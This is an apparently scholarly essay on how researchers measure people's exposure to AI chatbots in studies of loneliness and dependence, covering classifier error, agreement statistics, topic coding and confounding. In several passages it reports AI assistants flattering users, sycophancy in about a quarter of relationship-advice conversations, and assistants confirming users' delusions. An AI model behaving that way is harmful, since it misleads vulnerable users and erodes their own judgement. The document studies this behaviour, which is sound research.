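Anthropic combined fixed questions with clustering in a 2025 study of people who turn to Claude for emotional reasons. The *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) gives the prompts. The starting sample was 4,459,238 conversations from two weeks in April 2025. Claude first removed conversations whose main purpose was to produce content, because pilot work had shown that many apparent coaching conversations were requests for advertisements from people who ran coaching businesses.

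Claude then chose every category that applied from a list: psychotherapy or counselling, coaching, interpersonal advice, companionship, romantic roleplay, sexual roleplay, and other. To see what the list missed, the researchers separately had Claude assess whether each of 116,015 conversations was emotionally significant. The categories covered 86% of those it classified as significant. The rest often concerned medical information, dreams or poetry, which the researchers had deliberately excluded. A frightened person who asks what a lump might be would therefore have no dose under this definition.

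A yes-or-no question recorded whether Claude pushed back against, or refused to comply with, anything the user said or asked for. The measure is coarse. A conversation counts as pushback if the assistant blames the brother 12 times and once suggests that the sister hear his side, and also if it refuses to write an insulting poem.

To check the labels, three people practised on 11 conversations, settled their disagreements, and then labelled 100 more independently. Claude's labels matched theirs 93.9% of the time on content creation, 84.3% on the type of conversation and 89.8% on pushback.

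Anthropic also reports that heavy users didn't drive its results, because no category had more than 1.15 conversations per user in the sample. This doesn't contradict the concentration that Phang and colleagues found, since a sample with about one conversation per person can't show whether a few people have such conversations every day.

### Potential and effect

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) asked for a harder judgement: whether a conversation could leave the user disempowered. They count users as disempowered if their beliefs are inaccurate, or if their value judgements or actions don't fit their own values. Because a transcript seldom reveals what someone values, they rated the potential for three kinds of distortion, along with four "amplifying factors" that might make distortion more likely. They rated each as none, mild, moderate or severe.

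| Feature | What a severe case looks like |
|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | The assistant confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user |
| Value judgment distortion potential | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the assistant |
| Action distortion potential | The user leaves many decisions, in several areas of life, to the assistant |
| Authority projection (amplifying) | The user submits to the assistant's wisdom completely |
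| Attachment (amplifying) | The user no longer knows who they are without the assistant |
| Reliance and dependency (amplifying) | The user can't get through the day without it |
| Vulnerability (amplifying) | The user is in an acute crisis or imminent danger |

The data were 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model screened them and passed on 7.35% for a larger model to rate. The larger model detected severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of all conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe vulnerability in about one in 300.

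These figures don't measure how many people came to harm. Sharma and colleagues compare potential to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient knows, and may use that position well or badly. They also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message the assistant had drafted. They found such signs for distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, for distorted actions in 0.018%, and for value judgments in none. They regard these as lower bounds because someone who regrets a message may never tell the assistant. This is plausible only if the classifier produced few false positives, and they had checked it on only a handful of positive examples.

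The ratings are also an imperfect measure of what the assistant delivered, because they depend partly on how the user responded. The instructions describe a severe case of reality distortion as one in which the user rarely, if ever, pushes back. Two people could read the same confirmation of the same plot, and their conversations could be rated differently because only one of them objected. If a researcher used the ratings to test whether exposure makes people less critical, the measure of dose would already include part of the outcome.

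Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a newer classifier that focuses more closely on the assistant's behaviour. It checks whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position under pressure, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations that sought guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic acknowledges that its graders may miscategorise conversations, and that a transcript can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

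### What the accuracy figures mean

Sharma and colleagues report that 96.29% of their classifier's ratings fell within one severity level of a human's, and 74.29% matched exactly. On a scale with only four levels, "within one" is a lenient standard. A classifier that answered "mild" every time would meet it unless the human had said "severe". The standard also counts "severe" as a match for "moderate", so it can't show whether the 0.076% figure is right. The test consisted of 350 ratings of seven features in only 50 conversations, and one person supplied all the human labels.

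In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the screening step reportedly discarded 12.07% of those with any moderate or severe rating. The larger model assigned those ratings, so the test measures how often the two models agree, not how often either is right.

Raw agreement can mislead for another reason, which is that two raters will often agree by luck when one answer is much more common than the other. If Claude pushed back in only one conversation in ten, a classifier that always said no would agree with a perfect human rater 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that allows for this:

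κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if one label is much more common than the others. In *AROMA* (2026), a study of AI support for mental well-being, about 83% of the support in the transcripts was of one type, called nurturant. Two raters who each picked that label at random 83% of the time would agree on 72% of cases. One pair of raters in the study agreed on 81.2%, which gives a kappa of only 0.33. The researchers think kappa is too harsh on such lopsided labels and prefer Gwet's AC1, which is 0.74 for the same pair. Since the same ratings can produce 81.2%, 0.33 and 0.74, a table showing how often the raters chose each combination of labels is more useful to a reader.

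Outside researchers have tested their own version of a different OpenAI classifier, which sorts messages into asking for information, doing a task, and expressing oneself. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. One of the researchers labelled 194 conversations without seeing the classifier's labels. The classifier matched the researcher's labels 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.55. It found 78% of the conversations the researcher had labelled as expressing, but only 35% of the conversations it put in that category had the same label from the researcher.

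Expressing and asking are easy to confuse because a person who describes a painful illness and asks which foods to avoid is doing both. But the confusion has a large effect on the totals. If the classifier's precision of 35% and recall of 78% hold generally, then when it labels 20% of conversations as expressing, the true share is about 9% (20 × 0.35 / 0.78). Roy Chowdhury and Garimella treat their own figures for this category as upper bounds. Their other classifier, which separated work, coursework and personal use, did much better, with a kappa of 0.82.

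### When the feature is rare

Errors do the most damage when a feature is rare. The example below uses a prevalence of 0.076%, meaning that this share of conversations truly has the feature. The accuracies are invented. Sensitivity, the share of true cases that the classifier flags, is 90%. Specificity, the share of all other conversations that it correctly leaves alone, is 99%. Out of a million conversations, the result would be:

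| | Truly severe | Not severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 684 | 9,992 | 10,676 |
| Not flagged | 76 | 989,248 | 989,324 |
| Total | 760 | 999,240 | 1,000,000 |

Only 684 of the 10,676 flagged conversations, or 6.4%, are true cases. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV), which was 35% in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's test. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged conversations that lack the feature, here 99.99%. The PPV is low because ordinary conversations outnumber severe ones by more than a thousand to one, so even a small error rate makes most flags false.

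Now suppose a researcher compares the users in flagged and unflagged conversations on some outcome, such as a score for false beliefs. Let a be the average score after true exposure and b the average without it. If the classifier's errors are unrelated to the outcome, the flagged group is a mixture with an average of PPV × a + (1 − PPV) × b. The unflagged group averages (1 − NPV) × a + NPV × b. Subtracting one from the other gives:

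observed difference = (PPV + NPV − 1) × (a − b)

In the example the multiplier is about 0.064, so a true difference of 10 points would appear as 0.64. To detect it, a study would need groups roughly 240 times as large as it would with perfect labels. The same sensitivity and specificity do far less harm when the feature is common:

| Prevalence | PPV | Multiplier | A true difference of 10 appears as |
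|---|---|---|---|
| 0.076% | 6.4% | 0.064 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 48% | 0.48 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 91% | 0.90 | 9.0 |
| 30% | 97% | 0.93 | 9.3 |

In the sister's conversation, where 12 of 40 replies blame her brother, this classifier would flag about 11. Software can already provide a usable count of something that common, but its count would be less reliable when the dose is one extreme reply in a thousand conversations.

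The classifier that Sharma and colleagues used flagged 0.076% of conversations, which need not equal the true prevalence. Its specificity must have been well above 99%, because otherwise it would have flagged around 1% of conversations. But a very small change in specificity would still alter what the result means, since about 87% of the flagged conversations would be true cases at 99.99% and only about a third at 99.95%. A test on 50 conversations cannot distinguish between these two specificities.

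### Correcting the estimate by hand

A researcher can correct the totals without improving the classifier. She picks a random subset of conversations, has people label them by hand, and measures how far the classifier is off. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this for an average as follows:

corrected average = average classifier label over all conversations + average of (human label − classifier label) over the subset

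In the example, the classifier flags 1.07% of conversations. If the hand labels show that it overstates the share by 0.99 percentage points, the corrected figure is 0.08%. To estimate the link between exposure and an outcome, the researcher runs her analysis on everyone with the classifier's labels. She can then run it twice on the hand-labeled subset, once with each set of labels, and the difference between those two results shows how far the classifier's errors have moved her estimate.

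A simple random subset works badly for rare features, since 1,000 conversations would on average contain less than one severe case. Naoki Egami and colleagues proposed design-based supervised learning for social scientists, also in 2023. With this method, she can sample some kinds of conversation more often, as long as she knows each conversation's chance of selection and weights it accordingly. She might read 500 of the 10,676 flagged conversations, each representing about 21. She would expect 32 true cases among them, enough for a rough estimate of the PPV.

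The number of missed cases is much harder to estimate. If she reads 2,000 unflagged conversations and finds no severe case, the rate among all unflagged conversations could still be as high as about 0.15%. That would be nearly 1,500 missed cases in a million conversations, twice as many as the example contains in total.

Classifier errors that depend on the user can create a false link, just as misreported hours can. Suppose lonely people have conversations of 40 messages, other people have conversations of five, and no assistant ever uses a pet name. A classifier that is wrong about 1% of messages, and flags a conversation if it detects a pet name in any message, will flag 33% of the lonely people's conversations and 5% of the others'. The study would then report that pet names are almost seven times as common in lonely people's conversations.

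Classifiers make errors that follow a pattern. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers wrongly flagged CV advice and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's test, kappa for the asking, doing and expressing labels was 0.72 in Brazil and 0.44 in Nigeria, but each country had about 50 conversations, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

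Hand labels can correct errors of this kind too, because a properly drawn subset contains the same pattern of errors as the full data. But the people who label it shouldn't know the users' outcomes, or their own expectations may create a new pattern of errors. The corrected estimate is also only as accurate as the human labels. In *AROMA*, two people judged the orientation of the same 100 conversation segments and agreed on 79%.

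The hand labels that AI companies have published don't meet the sampling condition. To protect privacy, Anthropic's human raters mostly read conversations that users had chosen to submit, for example by pressing a feedback button, and people who do so may be unusually pleased or annoyed. A corrected estimate would require randomly chosen users who agree to let a stranger read their conversations, and those with the most to hide may be the most likely to refuse.

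## Does the topic belong in the dose?

The sister's hour and the programmer's are equal in minutes but differ in topic, since one conversation is about family and the other about code. The family label would also apply to the user whom the assistant advised to ring her brother and apologise, so topic is at best a partial description of what reached a user. It may still be worth recording if some subjects affect people more than others do and classifiers can tell those subjects apart.

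### How OpenAI sorts messages

OpenAI's best-known figures come from *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025). (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella later gave their study of donated histories the same main title.) A language model assigned each sampled message to one of 24 topics, which the researchers then grouped into broader categories. They classified messages rather than whole conversations because some people keep a single conversation going indefinitely and change subject many times. Because a message such as "make it shorter" means little by itself, the model could also read the ten messages before it.

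Practical guidance, which includes tutoring and health advice, made up 28.3% of messages. Writing made up 28.1% and seeking information 21.3%. Relationships and personal reflection came to 1.9%.

The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* cites the 1.9% as evidence that most users treat ChatGPT as a tool and not a friend. A share of messages can't show that, because it doesn't measure how those messages are spread across users. The figure would be 1.9% if every user sent one personal message in 53, and also if 1.9% of users, writing as often as everyone else, sent only personal messages. In the second case, a few people would be getting a very large dose. The total isn't small either, since people were sending more than 18 billion messages a week by mid-2025, and 1.9% of that is about 340 million.

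Others can easily get the unit wrong when they repeat the figure. The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* gives it as 1.9% of conversations. Even Chatterji and colleagues, in their abstract, describe the three largest categories as nearly 80% of "all conversations".

Newer data exist but don't directly replace the 1.9%. OpenAI regularly updates a page of high-level topics, which now covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 on accounts that individuals manage. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella applied the 24 topics to 202,590 donated conversations, the latest from February 2026. They also found that "expressing" conversations, in which users mainly express themselves, grew from a few percent to about a fifth or more in all four countries. These conversations can be about any subject, and their own check showed that the classifier overcounts them, so the growth is weak evidence that people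 talk more about relationships.

People who label topics by hand don't always agree. According to a critique of the OpenAI study on the blog Thoughtful Technologist, the study's human raters labelled 149 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and agreed on topic with a kappa of only 0.46. Agreement was higher in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), a study of requests for advice that checked labels on 100 prompts. With seven broad topics, kappa was 0.72 between the two human raters and about 0.61 between them and the model. With 25 narrower topics, it was 0.70 between the two humans and 0.55 to 0.57 between each human and the model. The researchers judged that the model fell short of human agreement by about the same amount on both lists, so on their account the finer list is harder to apply but adds no further systematic error.

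That study used topic only as a control variable, so moderate errors had little effect on its main result. They would matter more in a study that treated topic as the dose.

### A work email that turns into talk of burnout

Suppose a man asks ChatGPT to help him write to his manager about a missed deadline. His first 20 messages are about the email. In the 21st he writes that he hasn't slept properly for weeks and no longer sees the point of the job, and his last 10 messages are about that. Four coding rules, all modelled on published studies, give different results for this conversation.

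| Coding rule | Writing | Personal reflection |
|---|---|---|
| One label for each message | 20 messages | 10 messages |
| One label for the conversation, from its first five exchanges | Yes | No |
| One label for each block of ten exchanges, then a majority vote | Yes | No |
| Several labels allowed for the conversation | Yes | Yes |

If every conversation in a study looked like this one, the share of personal talk would be 33% under the first rule, 0% under the second and third, and 100% under the fourth.

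Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used the second rule to limit costs. It works for people who open a new chat for each task, but it misses whatever users bring up later, and people may take a while to mention something painful. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) uses the third rule to make labels for long conversations more reliable. Its prompt lets the model mark a block as "random or tangential", and the researchers discard those blocks. Dropping digressions makes sense in their study, which concerns collaboration on tasks, but in a study of loneliness a digression may be the exposure that the study needs to measure.

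Mixed conversations are common enough for this to matter. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) allowed several labels per conversation for what users asked the assistant to do, such as generating content or giving advice. The published shares add up to 227% in WildChat, 212% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 326% in ShareGPT, so the average conversation had more than two labels, and in ShareGPT more than three. Allowing only one label per conversation would have discarded more than half of the labels in each dataset.

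Coding every message avoids that loss, as long as researchers don't then treat one message as representative of the whole conversation. The Thoughtful Technologist critique reports a test on a conversation that was entirely about work until a casual last message. OpenAI's prompt returned "not work", which is a reasonable label for the last message but a bad one for the conversation.

None of these rules settles how to label the man's last ten messages. "I no longer see the point" sounds like personal reflection. If he asks how to sleep better, that message fits the same list's topic for health and self-care, which OpenAI counts as practical guidance. The 1.9% must therefore exclude some of the talk that loneliness researchers care about.

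Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also used software to group the conversations without a fixed list of categories. This revealed more topics that broad categories hide, including religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan and self-reflection in Brazil. But because they ran the software separately for each country, it produced no common list for comparing doses across countries.

### What happened when researchers chose the topic

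Surveys and logs can show only that people who discuss certain subjects differ from people who don't. To find out whether the subject itself has an effect, researchers have to assign it, as a British trial did with emotional and political conversations. In the four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly gave each participant one of three kinds of conversation:

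- personal, with a daily prompt such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for
- non-personal, with a daily prompt such as discussing how historical events shaped modern technology
- open-ended, with no set subject

They crossed these with three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice), which made nine groups of about 109 people. The 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT, or roughly 11 per participant per day. Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning use that people struggle to control or that disrupts their lives.

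The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that personal conversation slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce dependence and problematic use, compared with open-ended conversation. It also reported that non-personal conversation was associated with greater dependence among heavy users. The abstract did not mention an effect of topic on socialising.

The later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, no longer supports these findings. It reports no significant effect of conversation type, or of text versus voice, on any of the four outcomes. Citations of the trial as proof that personal conversations with a chatbot make people lonelier rely on the superseded version.

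The first analysis held daily time constant when estimating the effects of topic, which was risky because topic itself influenced how long people stayed. The open-ended group averaged 6.02 minutes a day, the personal group 5.12 and the non-personal group 4.92. Someone who spends ten minutes a day on set questions about history is probably keener on the chatbot, or has less else to do, than someone who spends ten minutes on a subject of her own choice. Comparing the groups at equal minutes therefore no longer compares similar people, even though they were assigned at random.

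The revised result doesn't rule out an effect of topic. With about 327 people for each kind of conversation, a comparison of two kinds could reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 standard deviations or more. If loneliness scores before and after the trial correlated at 0.8, and the analysis adjusted for the earlier score, the threshold would fall to about 0.13. Even then, by this rough calculation, the trial could have missed an effect of 0.10, the size Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI assistants for two weeks.

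The dose was also small. Participants used the chatbot for a little over five minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the four weeks. Every group used it, so the trial has no comparison with people who didn't. If all three kinds of conversation made people lonelier by the same amount, the groups would have looked alike at the end.

### Heavy use was a choice

The revised paper does report that participants who used the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. This link is a correlation, although it comes from a randomised trial, because the researchers randomised topic and mode but let participants choose how much to use the chatbot. Heavier use may have led to worse outcomes, worse outcomes may have led to heavier use, or something else may have caused both.

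Some evidence suggests that loneliness and the use of AI for companionship influence each other. In a 12-month study by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, described in PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, loneliness predicted later use of AI for companionship, and such use predicted later loneliness. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory, and all their data are self-reported.

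A trial that randomised time as well as topic could end some people's sessions after five minutes and ask others to stay for thirty.

### Topic or something that comes with it

Even if a larger trial found that personal conversations made people lonelier, it would not show which part of the conversations was responsible. People discussing personal topics reveal more about themselves, ask what they should do and write with more feeling. The assistant's replies also change. Anthropic found sycophancy more common in guidance about relationships than in guidance overall, and Sharma and colleagues rated the potential for distortion higher there too. Researchers who recorded only the topic would attribute the effects of all these differences to it.

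The trial's prompts bundled such features. A request to reflect on what one is grateful for invites disclosure and warm feelings but hardly any advice, whereas a personal prompt about whether to leave a husband would have invited much more advice. Both count as personal, but there is no reason to expect them to affect people in the same way.

The revised paper reports that users and the assistant behaved differently across conditions, but the outcomes didn't differ detectably. This is mild evidence that the features the prompts changed don't affect those outcomes, at least in the amounts that five minutes a day can deliver. We can infer little from it about features the prompts didn't change, which may include advice.

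To separate topic from its companions, an experimenter could keep the subject fixed and vary the rest. Everyone in one half of the study would discuss burnout, and everyone in the other half a neutral subject such as cooking. Within each half, the experimenter would randomise three more things:

- **Disclosure:** the participant talks about her own life, or about a character in a short story.
- **Advice:** the assistant recommends what to do, or only asks questions and explains.
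- **Tone:** the assistant is warm, or polite and neutral.

This makes 16 groups, but each comparison uses the whole sample, because half of all participants disclose and half don't. To detect an average effect of 0.10 standard deviations, the study would need about 3,100 people, or about 1,100 if scores before and after correlated at 0.8. It would need many more people to test whether, for example, advice matters only for burnout. All sessions should be the same length, and an additional group should use no chatbot.

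If burnout and cooking still had different effects when disclosure, advice and tone were the same, the topic would belong in the dose. If the difference disappeared, topic would have been a stand-in for one or more of those factors. The experimenter would have to check the transcripts before deciding, because some people will talk about their own exhaustion when asked about a character's, and a model told not to give advice may give it anyway. People also have less to disclose about cooking than about burnout, so disclosure may never be quite equal across the two topics.

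### Topic on the three tests

Different people can apply a list of broad topics fairly consistently, though the kappas of 0.46 and 0.72 show that agreement depends heavily on the list and the conversations. Consistent coding within one study also doesn't make its results comparable with another's. OpenAI uses 24 topics and Fang and colleagues coded their trial with 15, so the shares of personal talk in the two can't be compared.

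Topic does best on ease of measurement. OpenAI published its prompts, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella showed that two researchers without access to the company's data can run the same classifier on histories that users donate. Coding several labels for each message takes more work than coding one for each conversation, but it records the ten messages about burnout.

No experiment has yet shown that topic matters for loneliness, socialising, dependence or problematic use. Researchers also cannot assume that practical subjects are harmless and leave them out, because Zhao and colleagues saw loneliness fall among people who had mostly given up AI help with practical tasks. For now, topic is more useful for choosing which conversations to examine than for measuring what people received in them. A researcher with a million transcripts can use topic to find the ones about family quarrels, then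 count the replies in each that side with the user.

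## Is the user's emotional state part of the dose?

Two people can discuss the same topic and read the same replies while one is in tears and the other is calm. To decide whether they received the same dose, researchers must first separate four things often called "emotional state". A lasting condition, such as depression or chronic loneliness, persists for weeks or years. Opening mood is how a person feels when they start a chat. Expressed emotion is what their messages convey, which is all that OpenAI's emotional classifiers and Anthropic's vulnerability rating can detect. Later mood is how the person feels after the chat.

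Each can play more than one role in a study, depending on when it occurs and what the researcher wants to know.

| State | Usual role | Other possible role |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting condition | Confounder or moderator, if it came before the chats | Outcome, after months of use |
| Opening mood | Confounder or moderator | Outcome of earlier chats |
| Expressed emotion | Stand-in for opening mood, in the first message | Mediator, once the assistant's replies have influenced it |
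| Later mood | Outcome | Mediator, if the question is about something that happens afterwards |

### A bad evening

Suppose a lonely man often opens a chatbot after a bad evening, and a researcher wants to know whether chatting improves his bedtime mood, which he rates from 0 to 10. The invented figures below cover 20 evenings, and in this example chatting always raises his mood by one point.

| | Bedtime mood with chat | Bedtime mood without chat |
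|---|---|---|
| Bad evenings | 5 (8 evenings) | 4 (2 evenings) |
| Good evenings | 8 (2 evenings) | 7 (8 evenings) |
| Average | 5.6 | 6.4 |

The averages make chatting look harmful because he mostly chats on bad evenings, so opening mood is a confounder. If the researcher compares bad evenings with bad evenings and good with good, she recovers the true benefit of one point. Adjusting for loneliness would not help, since he is equally lonely on all 20 evenings, though it would help in a comparison between people if lonelier people both chat more and feel worse at bedtime.

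Suppose the researcher wants to know whether chatting makes the user less likely to ring a friend the next day. After a bad evening, he goes to bed upset 80% of the time without the chatbot and 40% of the time with it. He rings the friend on 60% of the days after he went to bed upset and on 20% of the days after he didn't. Chatting therefore lowers his chance of ringing from 52% to 36%. But if the researcher adjusts for bedtime mood, she finds no effect, because for a given bedtime mood he is equally likely to ring whether or not he chatted. Bedtime mood is a mediator here, so adjusting for it removes the effect she wanted to measure.

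The same adjustment can also create a false effect. If a user is still upset after a comforting chat, his evening was probably worse than one that left him equally upset without a chat. Other effects of very bad evenings would then look like effects of chatting.

Readers can easily misinterpret a model that includes a mediator, as a study of Character.AI users shows. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed 439 people for about a year. More intensive use was associated with less in-person contact, which was associated with lower well-being. With in-person contact in the model, the remaining link between use and well-being was no longer statistically significant (−0.06, p = 0.074), and the abstract describes the links as "mainly explained" by contact. Yet the indirect link through contact was only −0.02, less than half the size of the remaining link. Later use,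 contact and well-being were measured in the same survey, so their order is an assumption.

Expressed emotion is difficult to adjust for because the assistant helps to produce it. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) found that users and companion chatbots followed each other's emotional tone more closely in real dialogues than in randomly matched pairs. If a user's tenth message is calmer than the first, the chatbot's replies may be the reason. Adjusting for the user's average tone over the whole chat would remove some of the chatbot's effect, so the first message is a safer measure of the user's emotional state at the start.

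### Does distress change what the assistant delivers?

Toxicologists keep susceptibility separate from the amount a person takes in. A child and an adult who drink equal glasses of the same water swallow the same amount of lead, even though the child absorbs more. By this reasoning, depression moderates an assistant's effects and doesn't belong in the dose. If the definition of dose counted distress as an increase, researchers could not ask whether distressed people respond more strongly to the same replies.

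Whether the user's emotional state is part of the dose is still an open question. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* describes a large Japanese study in which the positive link between companion use and well-being was strongest among very lonely people. It also cites research linking intensive companion use and weak human support to lower well-being. Susceptibility may also vary from day to day, since Fabes and colleagues suggest that a recent rejection could make people respond to a chatbot more as they would to a person.

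The objection to the toxicologists' answer is that an assistant responds to distress, whereas water is the same whoever drinks it. If the man writes that he is miserable, he gets sympathy, and on a better evening he might get a recipe.

Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, linked the donated histories of 766 people to their answers on a depression questionnaire. Mental-health conversations made up 5.7% of the chats of people with at least moderate symptoms, and 3.1% of everyone else's. In a sample of mostly health conversations, ChatGPT's replies to people with at least moderate symptoms also scored slightly higher for uncritical agreement (1.58 against 1.42). That difference did not persist after adjustment for topic, model version and other factors. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT is generally no more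 sycophantic towards people with more symptoms, but that these people more often have conversations in which validation and advice matter.

Sehgal and colleagues' adjusted comparison is the right one for learning whether ChatGPT treats two people differently when they raise the same subject, but it may adjust too much for measuring dose. If depression leads people to raise painful subjects, and ChatGPT agrees more readily on those subjects, then depressed people receive more agreement partly through their choice of topic, and adjusting for topic removes that part of the difference. The labels came from a language model and had not been validated, so the size of any difference is uncertain.

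The user's distress is one cause of the delivered dose and need not be counted as part of it. If a transcript contains 12 comforting replies, that count is the same whatever prompted them. When distress also affects the outcome, it is a confounder.

### Loneliness and chatbot use over a year

A 12-month study by Folk and Dunn suggests that loneliness may be a result of chatbot use as well as a cause. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), they surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times. PsyPost reports that 2,149 people completed at least one survey and 979 completed all four. Each time, participants said how often in the past four months they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as companionship or advice on life decisions, and how emotionally isolated they had felt. Between 26% and 30%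 reported some social use in any one survey.

People who felt more isolated tended to report more social use four months later, and people whose social use increased tended to report more isolation at the next survey. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but the reverse relationship was not significant.

Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves, so a technology is less likely to shift it. Chance could also explain the result, because the analyses were exploratory and the study measured isolation with a single question. The study was also observational, so something else in people's lives could have increased both chatbot use and isolation, although Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as breakups.

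If loneliness affects chatbot use and chatbot use also affects loneliness, a single loneliness score per person is not enough. Loneliness in March may confound the effect of chatbot use in the spring, while loneliness in July may be an outcome of that use. Adjusting for the July score when estimating the effect of spring use would therefore mean adjusting for an outcome. But July loneliness may also influence use in the autumn, so the analysis needs statistical methods designed for states that change over time.

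Relief right after a chat is weak evidence of how lonely a user will be months later. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes an experiment by Dunn and colleagues in which a chatbot appeared to ease first-year students' negative mood, but reduced their loneliness no more than keeping a journal did and less than contact with another student. Wang (2026), in *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation*, randomly assigned 380 adults to a chatbot that coached them in handling emotions or one that mainly reassured them. Both brought the same immediate relief, but the coached group ended with more confidence in managing their own emotions. Wang would have missed this difference by measuring only mood afterwards.

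### Can emotion be read from text?

Researchers who have only transcripts must infer feelings from words, and how well this works depends on what people were writing or talking about. *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion* (Munin, Ong and colleagues, 2025) scored three kinds of text with lists of emotional words and compared the scores with people's own ratings. *In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language* (Carlier, Niemeijer and colleagues, 2022) did the same with voice notes and phone typing. *Metareasoning constraints couple narratives, affect and cognition* (2025) used language models to estimate people's answers to a depression questionnaire from accounts of their inner state. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) used simulated customer-service chats in which a person secretly played the bot.

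| Text | Agreement with the person's own report | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts of one's inner state | 0.56 to 0.78 | *Metareasoning constraints couple narratives, affect and cognition* |
| Spoken stories about emotional events | 0.51 to 0.64 | Munin and colleagues |
| Voice notes and phone typing | Up to 0.25 | Carlier and colleagues |
| Written stories about rejecting someone | 0.07 to 0.20 | Munin and colleagues |
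| Half-hour conversations between strangers | −0.13 to 0.04 | Munin and colleagues |
| Customer-service chats | 0.21 | *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* |

The customer-service figure is Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement and, like kappa, allows for chance. The other figures are correlations. Text matches people's feelings best when they have been asked to describe those feelings. In the strangers' conversations, the self-reports may partly explain the weak match, because a single rating has to summarize half an hour.

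The customer-service chats also show why agreement between raters is not enough to establish what a user felt. Outside readers agreed fairly well with one another about the customers' emotions (alpha of 0.61), but much less with the customers' own reports. They often saw gratitude where the customer had reported none, perhaps because people type "thank you" out of politeness, and they missed most of the fear and relief that customers reported.

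Language models are somewhat better than human readers at identifying a writer's emotions from text. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 people to label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts. Models from 2024 identified on average half of the emotions the writers had selected, while human readers identified less than a third. Newer models may do better, but no model can detect a feeling that left no trace in the text. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) found that the predictions of models trained on observers' labels agreed only modestly with people's own ratings of how positive they felt (about 0.3), but agreed much more closely (0.6 to 0.8) when the material was personally significant. Software may therefore recognise the lonely man's mood when he writes about his evening but miss it when he asks for a recipe.

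In logs from AI chatbots, the emotional tone of users' writing has differed from the mood they report. In *GenAI-DBT*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave students either a general chatbot or one that taught skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people who struggle to manage their emotions. The therapy group's language became more positive by 4.28 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.59 for the general chatbot group, but changes in self-reported mood did not differ significantly. The structured exercises may have encouraged positive wording. With 45 students across three groups, the trial could also have missed a real difference in mood.

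Lasting conditions are also hard to infer. Given two randomly chosen people, one with at least moderate depressive symptoms and one without, the best model that Sehgal and colleagues built from people's language would pick out the person with symptoms 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Expressed emotion is the better measure, however, for explaining how an assistant responded, even when it differs from what the user felt, because the assistant can respond only to what the user conveys. A researcher therefore needs the emotion in the man's messages to explain why he received sympathy. She would have to know how he felt to find out whether he was more susceptible to that sympathy.

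### Asking people at the time

In experience sampling, people answer a few short questions several times a day as they go about their lives. Carlier and colleagues prompted participants ten times a day for two weeks. The prompts came whether or not anything had happened, so the same method would record evenings when the lonely man felt bad but didn't use a chatbot. His researcher needs those evenings for comparison.

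This method is demanding for participants. In the study by Carlier and colleagues, 69 of the 114 eligible people agreed to take part. The 60 whose data the researchers kept answered 78% of the prompts and received up to €50. The prompts also stopped at 10 pm. A chatbot study on that schedule would miss many important conversations. Sehgal and colleagues found that people with more depressive symptoms had 14.2% of their chats between 11 pm and 5 am, compared with 9.7% for others.

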